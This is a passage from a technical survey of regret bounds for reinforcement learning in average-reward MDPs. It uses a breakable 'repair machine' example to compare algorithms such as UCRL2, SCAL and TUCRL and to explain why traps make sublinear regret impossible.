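In the repair example with p = 0.01, the difference in gain is 0.409 when ε = 0.1 and 0.024 when ε = 0.011. The smaller difference alone makes the second machine's bound 17 times larger. The lower bound of order √(DSAT) is consistent with logarithmic regret because its MDP depends on T, with a smaller advantage x for longer runs.

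Earlier logarithmic guarantees for MDPs required ergodicity in the strict sense. For ergodic MDPs, theorists have long known the smallest multiple of log T that regret can achieve, and they have tractable algorithms that reach it. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) extend the lower bound to communicating MDPs and find it much more complex there. The bound applies to "consistent" algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every MDP of the class. Their expected regret is at least K(M)·log T to leading order, where the constant K(M) depends on the MDP. Boone's *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* gives an algorithm that achieves this constant in every communicating MDP.

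K(M) is the lowest cost of collecting enough evidence, and four things determine it:

- the Bellman gap of each action, which is the expected total reward lost by taking it once and then acting optimally;
- the confusing models, which agree with the true MDP wherever optimal play keeps returning but have different optimal policies;
- the information that one try of an action gives against each confusing model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
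- a balance condition, that the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

In the repair machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, careful is optimal. A fast step earns an extra 0.5 but has a 1 percent chance of a breakage that loses 500, so its Bellman gap is 0.01 × 500 − 0.5 = 4.5. If p and ε are the only unknowns, the confusing models are those with ε > p, in which fast would be better. By the balance condition, each fast step leads to an average of ten steps in B. The alternative that is hardest to reject has both probabilities near 0.0018. Ruling it out takes about 90·log T fast steps, so K(M) ≈ 90 × 4.5 = 405. Over a million steps, that means about 1,240 fast steps and 12 breakages, for a loss of about 5,600 units of reward.

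With ε = 0.1, K(M) is zero, because Fast is the optimal setting and an agent that uses it observes both breakages and repairs as it works. The agent has to incur regret to gain information only when the cautious policy is optimal, because under that policy it never observes the outcomes it is avoiding.

UCRL2 does not achieve the optimal constant K(M) in general. Boone's example has two states, each with an action that keeps the agent there and gives the same reward, while moving between the states gives no reward. UCRL2 computes at least order log T policies and switches states about as often, so its regret is of order log T even though the optimal constant is zero. An asymptotically optimal agent must still visit both states more than logarithmically often, which Boone and Maillard call co-exploration. Boone's algorithm limits the number of switches by moving only when the least-tried optimal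 action elsewhere has been tried fewer times than the square root of the lowest count where the agent is.

K(M) can also jump between nearly identical MDPs. In another of Boone's examples, it is about 1.1 for one MDP but grows like 1/(2θ) for neighbours that differ from that MDP by a small amount θ. No finite amount of data can distinguish the first MDP from all its neighbours, so an agent can't simply calculate K(M) from its estimates. Boone's algorithm handles this by treating nearly optimal actions as optimal until the evidence rules them out.

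### Optimism and a fragile machine

Before the agent has tried an action, the confidence region for that action includes every possible outcome. UCRL2 therefore plans as if the action gave the maximum reward and led straight to the most valuable state. It treats an untested lever that would wreck a machine the same as one that would double its output. Bourel and colleagues note that extended value iteration causes unwanted exploration because it considers all plausible transitions, including those to states that have never followed the action. In experiments, UCRL2 and its variants go through a long burn-in phase before they learn. UCRL3, which Bourel and colleagues propose, shortens this phase by about a factor of ten.

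The repair machine with p = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 shows how long this can last. As long as half the confidence width for the fast setting is at least 0.01, the plausible set includes a machine that never breaks when run fast. That machine has the highest possible gain, 1, so UCRL2 chooses fast whenever the real machine works, apart from a few hundred careful steps. Half the width falls below 0.01 only after about 1.5 million fast steps. By then the real machine has broken nearly 15,000 times, 16 million steps have passed, and the agent has earned about 6.6 million less than it would have by always choosing careful. The constant K(M) corresponds to about 1,500 fast steps over the same period.

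All of that is recoverable. Each breakage lasts a thousand steps on average, and the agent eventually settles on the careful setting and loses very little per step from then on. With ε = 0, UCRL2 would make the same choices up to the first breakage, which would come after a hundred fast steps on average. The agent would then never earn anything again.

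## States that cannot be reached, and the bias span

A machine that can break permanently has an infinite diameter, and so does a machine whose list of states includes one that can never be reached. Unreachable states do no harm by themselves, and they are common because programmers usually list the states before they know which can occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, by Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, gives three examples from standard test problems.

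In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid screen image, but the player cannot reach it from a full wall. In Mountain Car, a state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, and the state space usually includes every combination. But the track ends at −1.2, so the car can get there only by moving left and never has a rightward velocity at that point. In the taxi problem, the state space includes every combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of the 500 combinations never occur.

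A designer could delete such states by hand, but that takes a lot of knowledge about the environment the agent is supposed to learn. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric consider the task tedious at best and sometimes impossible.

### How an unreachable state misleads an optimistic agent

UCRL2's optimism extends to states it has never visited. The highest plausible probability that an action leads to such a state shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action has been tried, but never reaches zero.

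Suppose an agent has one real state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and its list of states also contains a phantom state. In the optimistic model, either action eventually leads to the phantom, where the agent collects 1 per step forever. Both actions therefore have an optimistic gain of 1, since gain ignores any finite delay. They differ only in the reward the agent expects to miss on the way, which is 0.1 or 0.5 per step times the expected wait. The wait is proportional to √N, where N is the number of times the action has been taken, so UCRL2 compares 0.1·√N₁ with 0.5·√N₂ and picks the action with the smaller value. This keeps the two values roughly equal, with N₁ at about 25 times N₂. The agent therefore keeps taking the worse action about one step in 26, and its regret grows linearly, by about 0.015 per step, even though it can't make an irreversible mistake.

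### The bias and its span

The agent needs a way to tell a distant prize from a real one, and the bias provides it. The bias h*(s) is the expected total of (reward − g*) over an unlimited future, when an agent starts in s and acts optimally. It measures the one-off advantage of starting in s, after subtracting the average reward that the agent earns from anywhere. In a weakly communicating MDP it satisfies the optimality equation

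h*(s) + g* = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a)·h*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. Adding a constant to every h*(s) changes nothing, so only differences matter. The span, sp(h*), is the largest value of h* minus the smallest.

For the broken machine in the repair example, every action pays 0 and a repair comes with probability ε. The equation reads h*(B) + g* = ε·h*(W) + (1 − ε)·h*(B), which gives

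h*(W) − h*(B) = g*/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the bias span is 9.09 when p = 0.01 and 10 when p = 0. The diameter is infinite when p = 0, but the span stays finite because an optimal agent has no reason to go from W to B.

Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They use the same kind of walk that bounds UCRL2's optimistic values, from a worse state s₁ to a better state s₂, but they measure its cost more exactly. An agent that makes the walk loses only the steps it takes, and over a long run each of those is worth g* on average. Therefore

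h*(s₂) − h*(s₁) ≤ g* × (expected walking time),

which for the fastest walk is at most g*·D. (The difference in total reward between the two starting states need not settle down if play is periodic. Bartlett and Tewari handle that case by making the agent stay put at random, which leaves the bias unchanged and lengthens the walk exactly as much as it lowers the gain.)

The proof uses only walks towards the best state. Bartlett and Tewari call the longest of these the one-way diameter. In the repair machine, the one-way diameter is 1/ε, or 10 steps, and the span is exactly 0.909 × 10. The span can also be much smaller than the one-way diameter. If a state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and leads with probability 0.01 to a state that gives 1 per step forever, the one-way diameter is 100 and the diameter is infinite, but the span is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

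An unreachable state that leads only to itself makes an MDP multichain rather than weakly communicating. For an agent that starts among the reachable states, this is a technicality, because the agent never acts in the unreachable state. We can redefine that state to lead directly to a reachable one without changing the agent's experience.

### Limiting the span: REGAL and SCAL

Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, replaces UCRL2's search for the highest gain with a search for the plausible MDP that maximizes

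g* − C·sp(h*).

If a model includes a phantom state that offers a gain of 1 after an enormous wait, the model's span is also enormous, and the penalty on span offsets the higher gain. REGAL's regret is of order sp(h*)·S·√(AT), up to logarithms, in any weakly communicating MDP. But the right penalty C for an episode depends on how often the agent will visit each state during that episode, so nobody can run REGAL as stated. A variant, REGAL.C, avoids the problem by considering only models whose span is at most H, a number the user supplies. Its regret is of order H·S·√(AT), provided the true span does not exceed H.

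Supplying H amounts to assuming a limit on recovery times. In the repair example, g* is at least 0.5, so a span of at most 50 implies that repairs take no more than 100 steps on average. This gives the agent a positive lower bound on ε, which it cannot get by watching a working machine.

A third version, REGAL.D, was supposed to need no such promise. It guesses that an episode will last 2, 4, 8 or more steps, doubles the guess when it proves too short, and sets the penalty from the guess. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric found a sign error in the proof. If a stretch lasts n steps and the guess is ℓ, with n ≤ ℓ, the proof needs

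c·√n − (c/√ℓ)·n

to be at most zero, where c is a positive constant. Bartlett and Tewari replace n by ℓ in both terms and get zero. That is a valid upper bound for the first term but not for the second, which has a minus sign. If the guess is 1,024 and the stretch ends after 16 steps, the expression is 4c − 0.5c = 3.5c. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric tried to repair the proof and failed.

REGAL.C also posed a search problem that nobody could solve efficiently. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides an efficient way to solve it, an algorithm called SCAL. During planning, SCAL caps every state's value at H above the value of the worst state. In the phantom example with H = 1, the two actions are then worth at most 0.9 + c₁ and 0.5 + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the highest plausible probabilities of reaching the phantom. The agent picks the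 worse action only while c₂ exceeds c₁ by more than 0.4. This stops after a few dozen or a few hundred tries, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with time.

Bayesian methods need the same knowledge in another form. Some regret bounds for agents that sample a model from a probability distribution are proportional to the largest span of any model the distribution allows. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric consider an agent that moves between two states, with rewards 0 and 1, with probability θ at each step, which gives a span of 1/(2θ). A distribution that allows every positive θ therefore allows arbitrarily large spans, and the bound is infinite.

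### TUCRL and its truncation rule

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric propose an algorithm that needs no H, called TUCRL, for "truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning". The simplest remedy for phantoms would be to ignore every state the agent has not yet visited. But some of those states may be reachable and valuable, and an agent that never looks for them could also have linear regret. TUCRL therefore ignores a possible transition to an unvisited state only once the agent has tried the action more than about

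√(t/(S·A))

times by step t without seeing that transition. The idea is that a transition which exists at all should have a reasonably large probability, and that otherwise the agent should explore elsewhere first.

The limit rises with t, so the agent reconsiders destinations it had ruled out. For a repair machine with one phantom state, S·A = 6. At step 600,000 the limit is 316, so an action with 500 tries is past it. If the agent does not use that action again, the limit overtakes its count at step 1.5 million, and the phantom becomes a possible destination again. These searches are rare. With S_C reachable states, TUCRL takes at most 2·(√(S_C·A·T) + S_C·A) steps with actions below the limit, or about 4,000 in a million for two reachable states and two actions.

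The total regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order

D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T) + D_C²·S³·A.

D_C is the diameter of the communicating part alone, and Γ_C is the largest number of states that one action there can lead to. The leading term no longer depends on the unreachable states. They still affect the second term, which covers an early phase in which regret may grow linearly.

In the taxi problem with its 100 unreachable states, UCRL2's regret grew linearly over 20 runs, while TUCRL learned. With those states removed, TUCRL did slightly worse than UCRL2. SCAL beat TUCRL because it had prior knowledge of the span. The experimenters shrank the confidence intervals to a hundredth of their theoretical width, so these runs illustrate the mechanism but do not test the guarantee, which assumes the full width.

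According to its abstract, TUCRL can learn efficiently in "any finite Markov Decision Process". That claim depends on the paper's Assumption 1, that the agent starts in the communicating set. In a weakly communicating MDP, the assumption excludes only starts in a transient state, such as a machine with p = 0 that is broken on delivery. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric leave that case open.

For multichain MDPs, TUCRL requires a much stronger assumption, that some policy leads back to the start from every state the agent can reach. The MDP can have any number of states that the agent cannot reach. A machine with p = ε = 0 that starts in W satisfies the assumption because the agent can never get to B. A machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0 does not, because the agent can get to B and then cannot leave.

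### Why logarithmic regret is out of reach

In another experiment, with three states and an infinite diameter, SCAL's regret seemed to grow logarithmically, while TUCRL's grew like √T and jumped each time the algorithm searched again for the unreachable state. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric prove that every algorithm without prior knowledge faces this choice.

Their example is the one with an unknown probability ε from the start of this report. In state x, one action pays 1/2 per step. The other pays nothing but leads with probability ε to state y, where the agent can earn 1 per step. If ε is zero, every try of the second action wastes 1/2. The lemma considers two goals:

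- for every positive ε, the expected regret falls below T/6 after a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/ε;
- for ε = 0, the expected regret eventually stays below some constant times a power of log T.

No algorithm achieves both. Suppose an algorithm's regret at ε = 0 is at most 10·log T. Over a million steps that is 138, so it tries the second action at most 276 times on average. Now let ε be 0.001. The probability that none of those tries succeeds is at least 0.999²⁷⁶, or 76 percent, and until one succeeds the agent sees what it would see if ε were zero. Its expected regret after a million steps is therefore at least 380,000, even though an agent that kept trying would reach y after 1,000 steps on average. A long enough run solves the problem for ε = 0.001, but the required length grows exponentially with 1/ε.

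UCRL2's logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs does not contradict the lemma, because UCRL2 assumes that y is reachable. If y is not reachable, the search never ends. SCAL avoids this by excluding in advance every positive ε below 1/H, and it may fail for those values. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) shows the same division in a different model. In that model, regret must grow faster than log T unless the learner knows a bound on the bias span, in which case it can be logarithmic.

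### The best rates so far

Theorists took fifteen years to show that an algorithm can achieve the √T rate without being given the span. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Needs a bound H on the span | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C (2009) | H·S·√(AT) | yes | no |
| SCAL (2018) | H·√(ΓSAT) | yes | yes |
| TUCRL (2018) | D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T) | no | yes |
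| EBF (2019) | √(HSAT) | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | no | yes |
| FOCUS (2026) | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | no | yes |

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) introduced EBF, which estimates differences in bias from the agent's own history. For each trip from one state to another, EBF adds up (reward − g*) along the way. If the agent acts optimally, the expected total is the difference in bias between the two states. In the repair machine with ε = 0.1, the trip from B to W lasts ten steps on average at −0.909 each, or −9.09 in all. A learner does not always act optimally and does not know g*, but the errors from both are small if its regret is small. EBF can then use these estimates to discard models whose biases do not fit the data.

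EBF's rate matches the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, whose hard examples have a span of the same order as their diameter. But it conflicts with a stronger lower bound, of order d·√(SAT) for a one-way diameter d, which Bartlett and Tewari had announced with a proof sketch. For large d, EBF's √(dSAT) is well below that bound. Osband and Van Roy warned in 2016 that the stronger bound has no rigorous proof. The sketch includes the regret from testing all the candidate actions, but with the values it uses, those tests would take about d²·T steps, and the run lasts only T steps.

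*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) proves that an algorithm, PMEVI-DT, can achieve a span-based rate without knowing the span in every weakly communicating MDP. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric had suspected that this was impossible. PMEVI-DT estimates biases much as EBF does and also caps the span at T^(1/5), which grows with the length of the run. The guarantee requires T to be at least the fifth power of the span, which is about 62,000 steps for the repair machine with a span of 9.09 and 31 trillion for the one with ε = 0.001 and a span of 500. The stated running time is proportional to the diameter D, so it gives no limit when D is infinite.

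*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the number of steps needed before the optimal rate holds. Its algorithm, FOCUS, combines SCAL's cap with a discount factor very close to 1. According to the paper, PMEVI-DT achieves the optimal rate only when T exceeds sp(h*)¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, while FOCUS needs sp(h*)²·S³·A. For two states, two actions and a span of 9.09, these thresholds are over 10²⁷ steps for PMEVI-DT and about 1,300 for FOCUS, ignoring constants and logarithms.

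Knowing the span still helps, because it reduces the extra term in FOCUS's regret from order sp(h*)²·S³·A to order sp(h*)·S²·A. For a span of 500 in the two-state machine, that is a reduction from 4 million to 4,000. Zamir and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the squared dependence on the span without this knowledge. Their proof uses a pair of worlds similar to those in the impossibility lemma. In the first, a distant state gives a reward of 1 forever. In the second, it gives that reward once and sends the agent back. The agent must go there to find out which world it is in. In the second world the trip is a waste, and an agent that knew the span was small could have skipped it. An agent with a simulator need not make the trip, and *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* shows that, in this setting, an algorithm can achieve the optimal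 span-based rate without knowing the span.

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* proves that the number of samples needed to measure the span cannot be bounded in terms of S, A and the span itself, even with a simulator. In its example, one policy has a gain of 1/2 and a span of 1/2. A second policy has gain R and depends on a transition with a probability of, for example, 0.01. When R = 0.499, the first policy is optimal and the span is 0.5, but when R = 0.501, the second is optimal and the span is about 51. The closer R is to 1/2, the more samples it takes to tell which policy is optimal, and therefore which span is correct.

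The same paper shows that a small span does not guarantee a quick PAC result in a single run. In its example, all the reward is in one state, from which the agent very rarely slips into another, and it must then perform an exact sequence of actions to get back. An agent that knows the sequence returns within a few steps, so the span is at most S. A learner can find the sequence only after a slip, which takes on the order of A^(S−1)/η steps to occur, where η is the tolerance. An agent judged by regret loses nothing while it waits, but a PAC learner must output a policy that works from every state, so it cannot stop until it has learned the sequence.

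## What happens as return becomes slow and then impossible

With p = 0.01, the UCRL2 bound applies to the repair machine for every positive ε, but not for ε = 0. As ε approaches zero, the bound takes longer to become useful.

### The cost of one test

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the fast setting can break the machine, and the probability p of a breakage on each fast step is either 0.01 or 0. A single breakage would show that p = 0.01. If p = 0.01, the probability of n fast steps without a breakage is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. The agent therefore needs about 300 fast steps without a breakage to rule out p = 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, but if p is 0.01, taking that many steps breaks the machine with probability 95 percent. The test is no safer for smaller values of p, because the agent needs more steps to rule them out. Ruling out p = 0.001 takes about 3,000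 steps, and if that is the true value, the chance of a breakage is again 95 percent.

Once ε is below p, careful is the better setting, and an average breakage loses 0.5/ε compared with it:

| Repair probability ε | Average repair time at one step per second | Average loss from one breakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17 minutes | 500 |
| 0.000001 | 12 days | 500,000 |
| 0 | never repaired | 0.5 per step, forever |

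The loss in the last row is 0.5 per step, which is half the maximum reward and all that a careful agent would still have earned.

### When the UCRL2 bound becomes informative

Regret over T steps can never exceed T, so a larger bound is true but vacuous. The bound that Jaksch and colleagues prove for UCRL2, 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)), is below T only when

T > 34²·D²·S²·A·ln(T/δ).

For two states and two actions, the right-hand side is 9,248·D²·ln(T/δ). Solving for T with δ = 0.05 gives these thresholds:

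| Diameter D | UCRL2 bound drops below T after | At one step per second | D·S·A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (ε = 0.1) | 2.27 billion steps | 72 years | 400 steps |
| 1,000 (ε = 0.001) | 271 billion steps | 8,600 years | 4,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 (ε = 0.000001) | 4 × 10¹⁷ steps | 12.8 billion years | 4 million steps |

These thresholds understate how long the bound takes to become informative. When ε = 0.001, the optimal gain is 0.5, so no agent can lose more than 0.5 per step, and the bound is uninformative until it drops below T/2, which takes 36,000 years. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about a million years.

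The last column comes from the lower bound, which is of order √(DSAT). If an algorithm had a regret bound of exactly √(DSAT), that bound would drop below T at T = DSA. There is a simple reason for a number of this size. An agent that must try A actions in each of S states, and needs a trip of D steps before each try, spends DSA steps on trying everything once. (The lower bound assumes at least ten states and ten actions, so for the two-state machine DSA is only a rough guide.)

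For D = 1,000, the UCRL2 threshold is 68 million times DSA, which is the product of 1,156 from the constant 34, 29 from the logarithm, and 2,000 from an extra D·S. Later algorithms have removed the extra D·S from the leading term of the bound, so that factor does not reflect any real difficulty of learning. UCRL2 also does far better than its bound. On the machine with ε = 0.001, it switches away from the fast setting after about 16 million steps, compared with a threshold of 271 billion.

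Sixteen million is still 4,000 times DSA, and most of that gap is due to the algorithm. On the same machine (span 500), the FOCUS algorithm of Zamir and colleagues reaches the optimal rate after about 4 million steps, or 8,000 if the agent knows the span in advance, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older algorithm EBF has the same leading term but needs about 8 × 10¹⁸ steps to reach that rate, so an algorithm with a better rate does not necessarily have a guarantee that takes effect sooner.

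No algorithm can eliminate the early losses. In the worst case, they grow with the square of the span if the agent does not know the span, and Zamir and colleagues prove that they grow in proportion to the span even if the agent knows it. Both bounds grow without limit as ε approaches zero, because the span is 0.5/ε once ε is below p.

### Linear, square-root and logarithmic phases

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, which introduced TUCRL, combines three upper bounds on UCRL2's expected regret: T itself and, ignoring constants and smaller terms, D·√(ΓSAT·log T) and D²·Γ·S·A·log T/gap. The gap is the difference between the best and second-best gain. The smallest bound at a given T applies, which produces three phases.

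Regret may grow linearly at first, for at most about D²ΓSA steps, ignoring logarithms. It then grows like √T and finally like log T. Setting the √T and log T bounds equal shows that the square-root phase is longer than the linear phase by a factor of order 1/gap². For the machine with ε = 0.001, the gap is 0.409 and 1/gap² is 6. For ε = 0.011, where the two settings are almost equally good, the gap is 0.024 and 1/gap² is about 1,700.

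As ε falls, the limit on the linear phase grows like 1/ε². The TUCRL paper calls an algorithm efficient if its regret becomes sublinear after a number of steps polynomial in the MDP's parameters. Since 1/ε² is a polynomial in D, UCRL2 meets this definition even when its guarantee is vacuous for 12.8 billion years.

Sublinear regret describes how regret grows over longer and longer runs on one fixed machine. For a run of fixed length, a small enough ε is practically the same as zero. If ε is one in a billion, a machine that breaks at the start of a million-step run is still broken at the end with probability 99.9 percent. In that case, the agent has the same history as it would with ε = 0, but the theorem covers only the machine with ε above zero.

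### Quasi-traps

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, calls serious but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps" because they act like traps over short timescales. She objects that most known regret bounds contain a parameter for how bad a mistake can be, such as the diameter, the bias span or the mixing time, so the worst possible mistake determines the entire guarantee. Suppose an office robot can spill coffee, which takes a minute to clean up, or fall down the stairs and need a month of repairs. Its diameter is at least a month even if it does all its work far from the stairs.

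Kosoy's bound in *Dimensional regret without resets* contains such a parameter, the largest bias span of any environment the agent considers possible. As in other Bayesian bounds, this parameter is infinite for an agent that considers every positive ε possible. If it is finite, every state within a given one of those environments has the same long-run value, which Kosoy describes as a no-traps condition.

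One reply is that a worst-case bound need not describe a typical environment. The diameter in particular includes trips that a sensible agent never makes. In the example from *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* where the agent very rarely slips out of the rewarding state, the diameter is

D = S − 1 + A^(S−1)/(16η).

With ten states, four actions and a tolerance η of 0.1, the diameter is about 164,000 steps, but the bias span is at most 10. An agent would spend nearly all of those steps waiting for a slip.

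Some bounds are also smaller in easier environments. The leading term of the bound for FOCUS depends on how random the transitions are along the agent's path. If they are deterministic, this term disappears and regret hardly grows with T. Suppose a wrong turn always delays a delivery robot by exactly 1,000 steps. The robot learns where the turn leads by taking it once, so it doesn't have to repeat the turn to estimate a probability. The span still appears in the smaller terms of the bound.

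Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) prove in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* that optimistic algorithms can achieve logarithmic regret that doesn't depend on any diameter-like quantity. But their result only partly supports the reply, because it is for episodic MDPs, where the episode length limits how much reward a mistake can lose.

The reply is weaker still for the repair machine, because regret is high on this machine itself, not just on the worst machine in its class. Boone and Maillard's constant K(M), the lowest multiple of log T that regret can achieve in a given MDP, is about 405 for ε = 0.001 and about 64,000 for ε = 0.000001. At the smaller ε, the agent needs fewer fast steps, about 13 per unit of log T instead of 90, because even a short series of very long repairs is strong evidence. But each fast step adds about a thousand times as much regret.

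Kosoy suggests that applying methods for avoiding real traps to quasi-traps could also give much stronger bounds. In the repair example, such a method would have to learn about ε without breaking the machine.

### Why regret is linear when return is impossible

When ε = 0, no algorithm can have sublinear regret on both of the following machines. Each starts in the working state W, and the agent doesn't know which one it has. The safe machine has p = 0, so the best policy always chooses fast and has a gain of 1. The fragile machine has p = 0.01, so the best policy always chooses careful and has a gain of 0.5.

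Take any learning algorithm, and let C be the expected number of careful steps it takes in T steps on the safe machine. Each of them loses 0.5, so

Regret(safe) = C/2.

Now run the same algorithm on the fragile machine. Until the machine breaks, the agent sees exactly what it would see on the safe one and therefore makes the same choices with the same probabilities. The fragile machine survives n fast steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. The expected number of fast steps it can take while working is therefore at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and these earn at most 100 units of reward. The expected number of careful steps on the working machine is at most C, and these earn at most C/2. After the breakage the agent earns nothing. The best policy earns T/2, so

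Regret(fragile) ≥ T/2 − 100 − C/2.

Adding the two results eliminates C:

Regret(safe) + Regret(fragile) ≥ T/2 − 100.

An agent that is always fast has all of this regret on the fragile machine, and one that is always careful has all of it on the safe machine. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and then sticks to one setting splits the regret evenly. No algorithm can do much better than that on both machines at once, because at least one of the two regrets is always T/4 − 50 or more.

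Low regret on the safe machine therefore requires the agent to break the fragile one. Suppose an algorithm's regret on the safe machine is 100√T. Over a million steps that is 100,000, so its regret on the fragile machine is at least 399,900. Over a hundred million steps, the regret on the fragile machine is at least 49 million, which is 98 percent of what a careful agent would have earned.

A similar inequality holds when ε is positive but small. The probability of a repair within T steps is at most εT, and a repaired machine can earn the agent at most T more. The sum of the two regrets is therefore at least T/2 − 100 − εT². With ε = 0.000001 and T = 100,000, this is 39,900, so one of the regrets must be at least 0.199 per step. No algorithm can avoid linear regret in runs much shorter than 1/ε but long enough that 100 steps hardly matter. A better proof or algorithm can shorten UCRL2's linear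 phase from order 1/ε² towards 1/ε, but no further.

The two machines are a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues. Their agent has no safe action, so its uninformed first choice determines the outcome. The repair agent always has a safe action, careful operation, and may even know that it is safe, but this does not help because careful operation is the wrong policy on the safe machine. Plaut and colleagues' explanation covers both cases. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so an agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

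The problem was described before it had this name. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a pair of environments, credited to a 2005 book by Hutter, such that every policy has linear regret in at least one of them. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes a three-state version called "Heaven and hell". *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states the same conclusion for general environments, which need not be MDPs.

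*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls a multichain MDP "irrecoverable" if its components have different optimal gains, and argues that sublinear regret is unachievable in such an MDP. The claim is slightly too broad because the definition includes the repair machine with p = ε = 0, which is harmless to an agent that starts in W.

### What the proof leaves open

The lower bound depends on several assumptions, and a guarantee becomes possible if one of them fails. One assumption is that the agent must do well on both machines. Assuming that the MDP is communicating removes this requirement by excluding the fragile machine. Prior knowledge can also remove it if the agent can use that knowledge to identify its machine. The algorithms in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* require the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but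 not with what probability. For the fragile machine, the graph has an arrow from W to B under the fast setting and no arrow back. An agent that knows this can choose the careful setting without ever trying the fast one.

The graph is much less useful when ε is small but positive, because it has the same arrow from B to W whether the repair probability is 0.1 or one in a million. The algorithms in that paper are guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy if they receive enough data from all the relevant parts of the MDP, but this guarantee is not a regret bound. Collecting the data may take several trajectories, according to the paper, and an agent with only one machine may break it before collecting enough.

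The proof also assumes that the agent can learn about breakages only by risking one, and that it never gets a second machine. Simulators and mentors remove the first restriction, and resets remove the second. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* proposes letting the agent start several times in different parts of a multichain MDP. It conjectures that expected regret would grow at least linearly with the number of separate parts, because the agent has to test each part like another arm of a bandit.

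Another way to avoid the problem is to change the benchmark. The proof compares the agent with the best policy from W even after the machine has broken. If the comparison starts from the agent's current state instead, an agent with a broken machine has no further regret, since no policy can earn anything there. Plaut and colleagues object that by this standard an agent that enters Hell is a success.

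Finally, a designer can give up worst-case guarantees and assign probabilities to the two machines. Kosoy points out in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that requiring regret to diminish is problematic when there are traps, but Bayes-optimality remains well defined. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its expected reward given its initial beliefs. Suppose it assigns probability w to the machine being safe. Over a long run, it should choose fast if w is above one half and careful if w is below. Its expected regret is then about T/2 times the smaller of w and 1 − w.

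With w = 0.9, the agent runs the machine fast and expects to lose about 0.05 per step. Its regret is still linear, but no other policy does better given the same beliefs. Finding such a policy is easy for two machines but hard in general. Kosoy notes that without traps, polynomial-time algorithms can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in the long run. With traps, the problem is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so probably no efficient method solves every large case.

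## Simulators, resets and a single run

An agent with a simulator can test the repair machine's fast setting without running the real machine. An agent with resets gets a working machine back after every breakage. An agent with neither can recover only if the environment contains a path from the broken state back to a working one.

### Learning from a simulator

The simulator in these theorems is a generative model, which takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a next state drawn with the true probabilities. The learner can therefore sample transitions from the broken state repeatedly without ever being in it. Sampling earns and loses no reward, so theorists count samples instead of regret. The aim is to find a policy whose gain is within a tolerance η of the optimum from every starting state.

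The algorithm of Zurek and Chen takes the same number of samples for every action in every state and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It then solves the resulting MDP with a discount factor of 1 − η/(12·sp(h*)), where the user supplies an upper limit on the span. In a weakly communicating MDP the total number of samples it needs is, up to constants and logarithms,

SA·sp(h*)/η²,

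and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For the repair machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the span is 500, so a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 200,000 samples.

The formula fails in a multichain MDP. When ε = 0, the machine's span is zero because its permanent loss appears only in the gain. The formula therefore implies that zero samples are enough, but a learner needs about 1/p samples of the fast action to see a single breakage. Until then, the action seems to give a reward of 1 forever. Zurek and Chen show the formula's failure with an almost identical example.

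They therefore add a second quantity, the transient time B (here a number of steps, not the broken state). It is the largest expected number of steps an agent spends in transient states before it enters a recurrent class, over all stationary deterministic policies and starting states. On the fragile machine, an agent following "always fast" leaves the working state after 100 steps on average and never returns, so B = 100.

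In a weakly communicating world the optimal gain is the same from every state, so a learner can ignore the states that every policy leaves for good. In a multichain world, what the agent does in a transient state can decide where it stays forever, and B measures how far ahead it must look to find out. Even an agent that knows p exactly will choose fast if it discounts too heavily. For p = 0.01, careful has the higher discounted value only when the effective horizon exceeds 101 steps. With B included, the number of samples becomes

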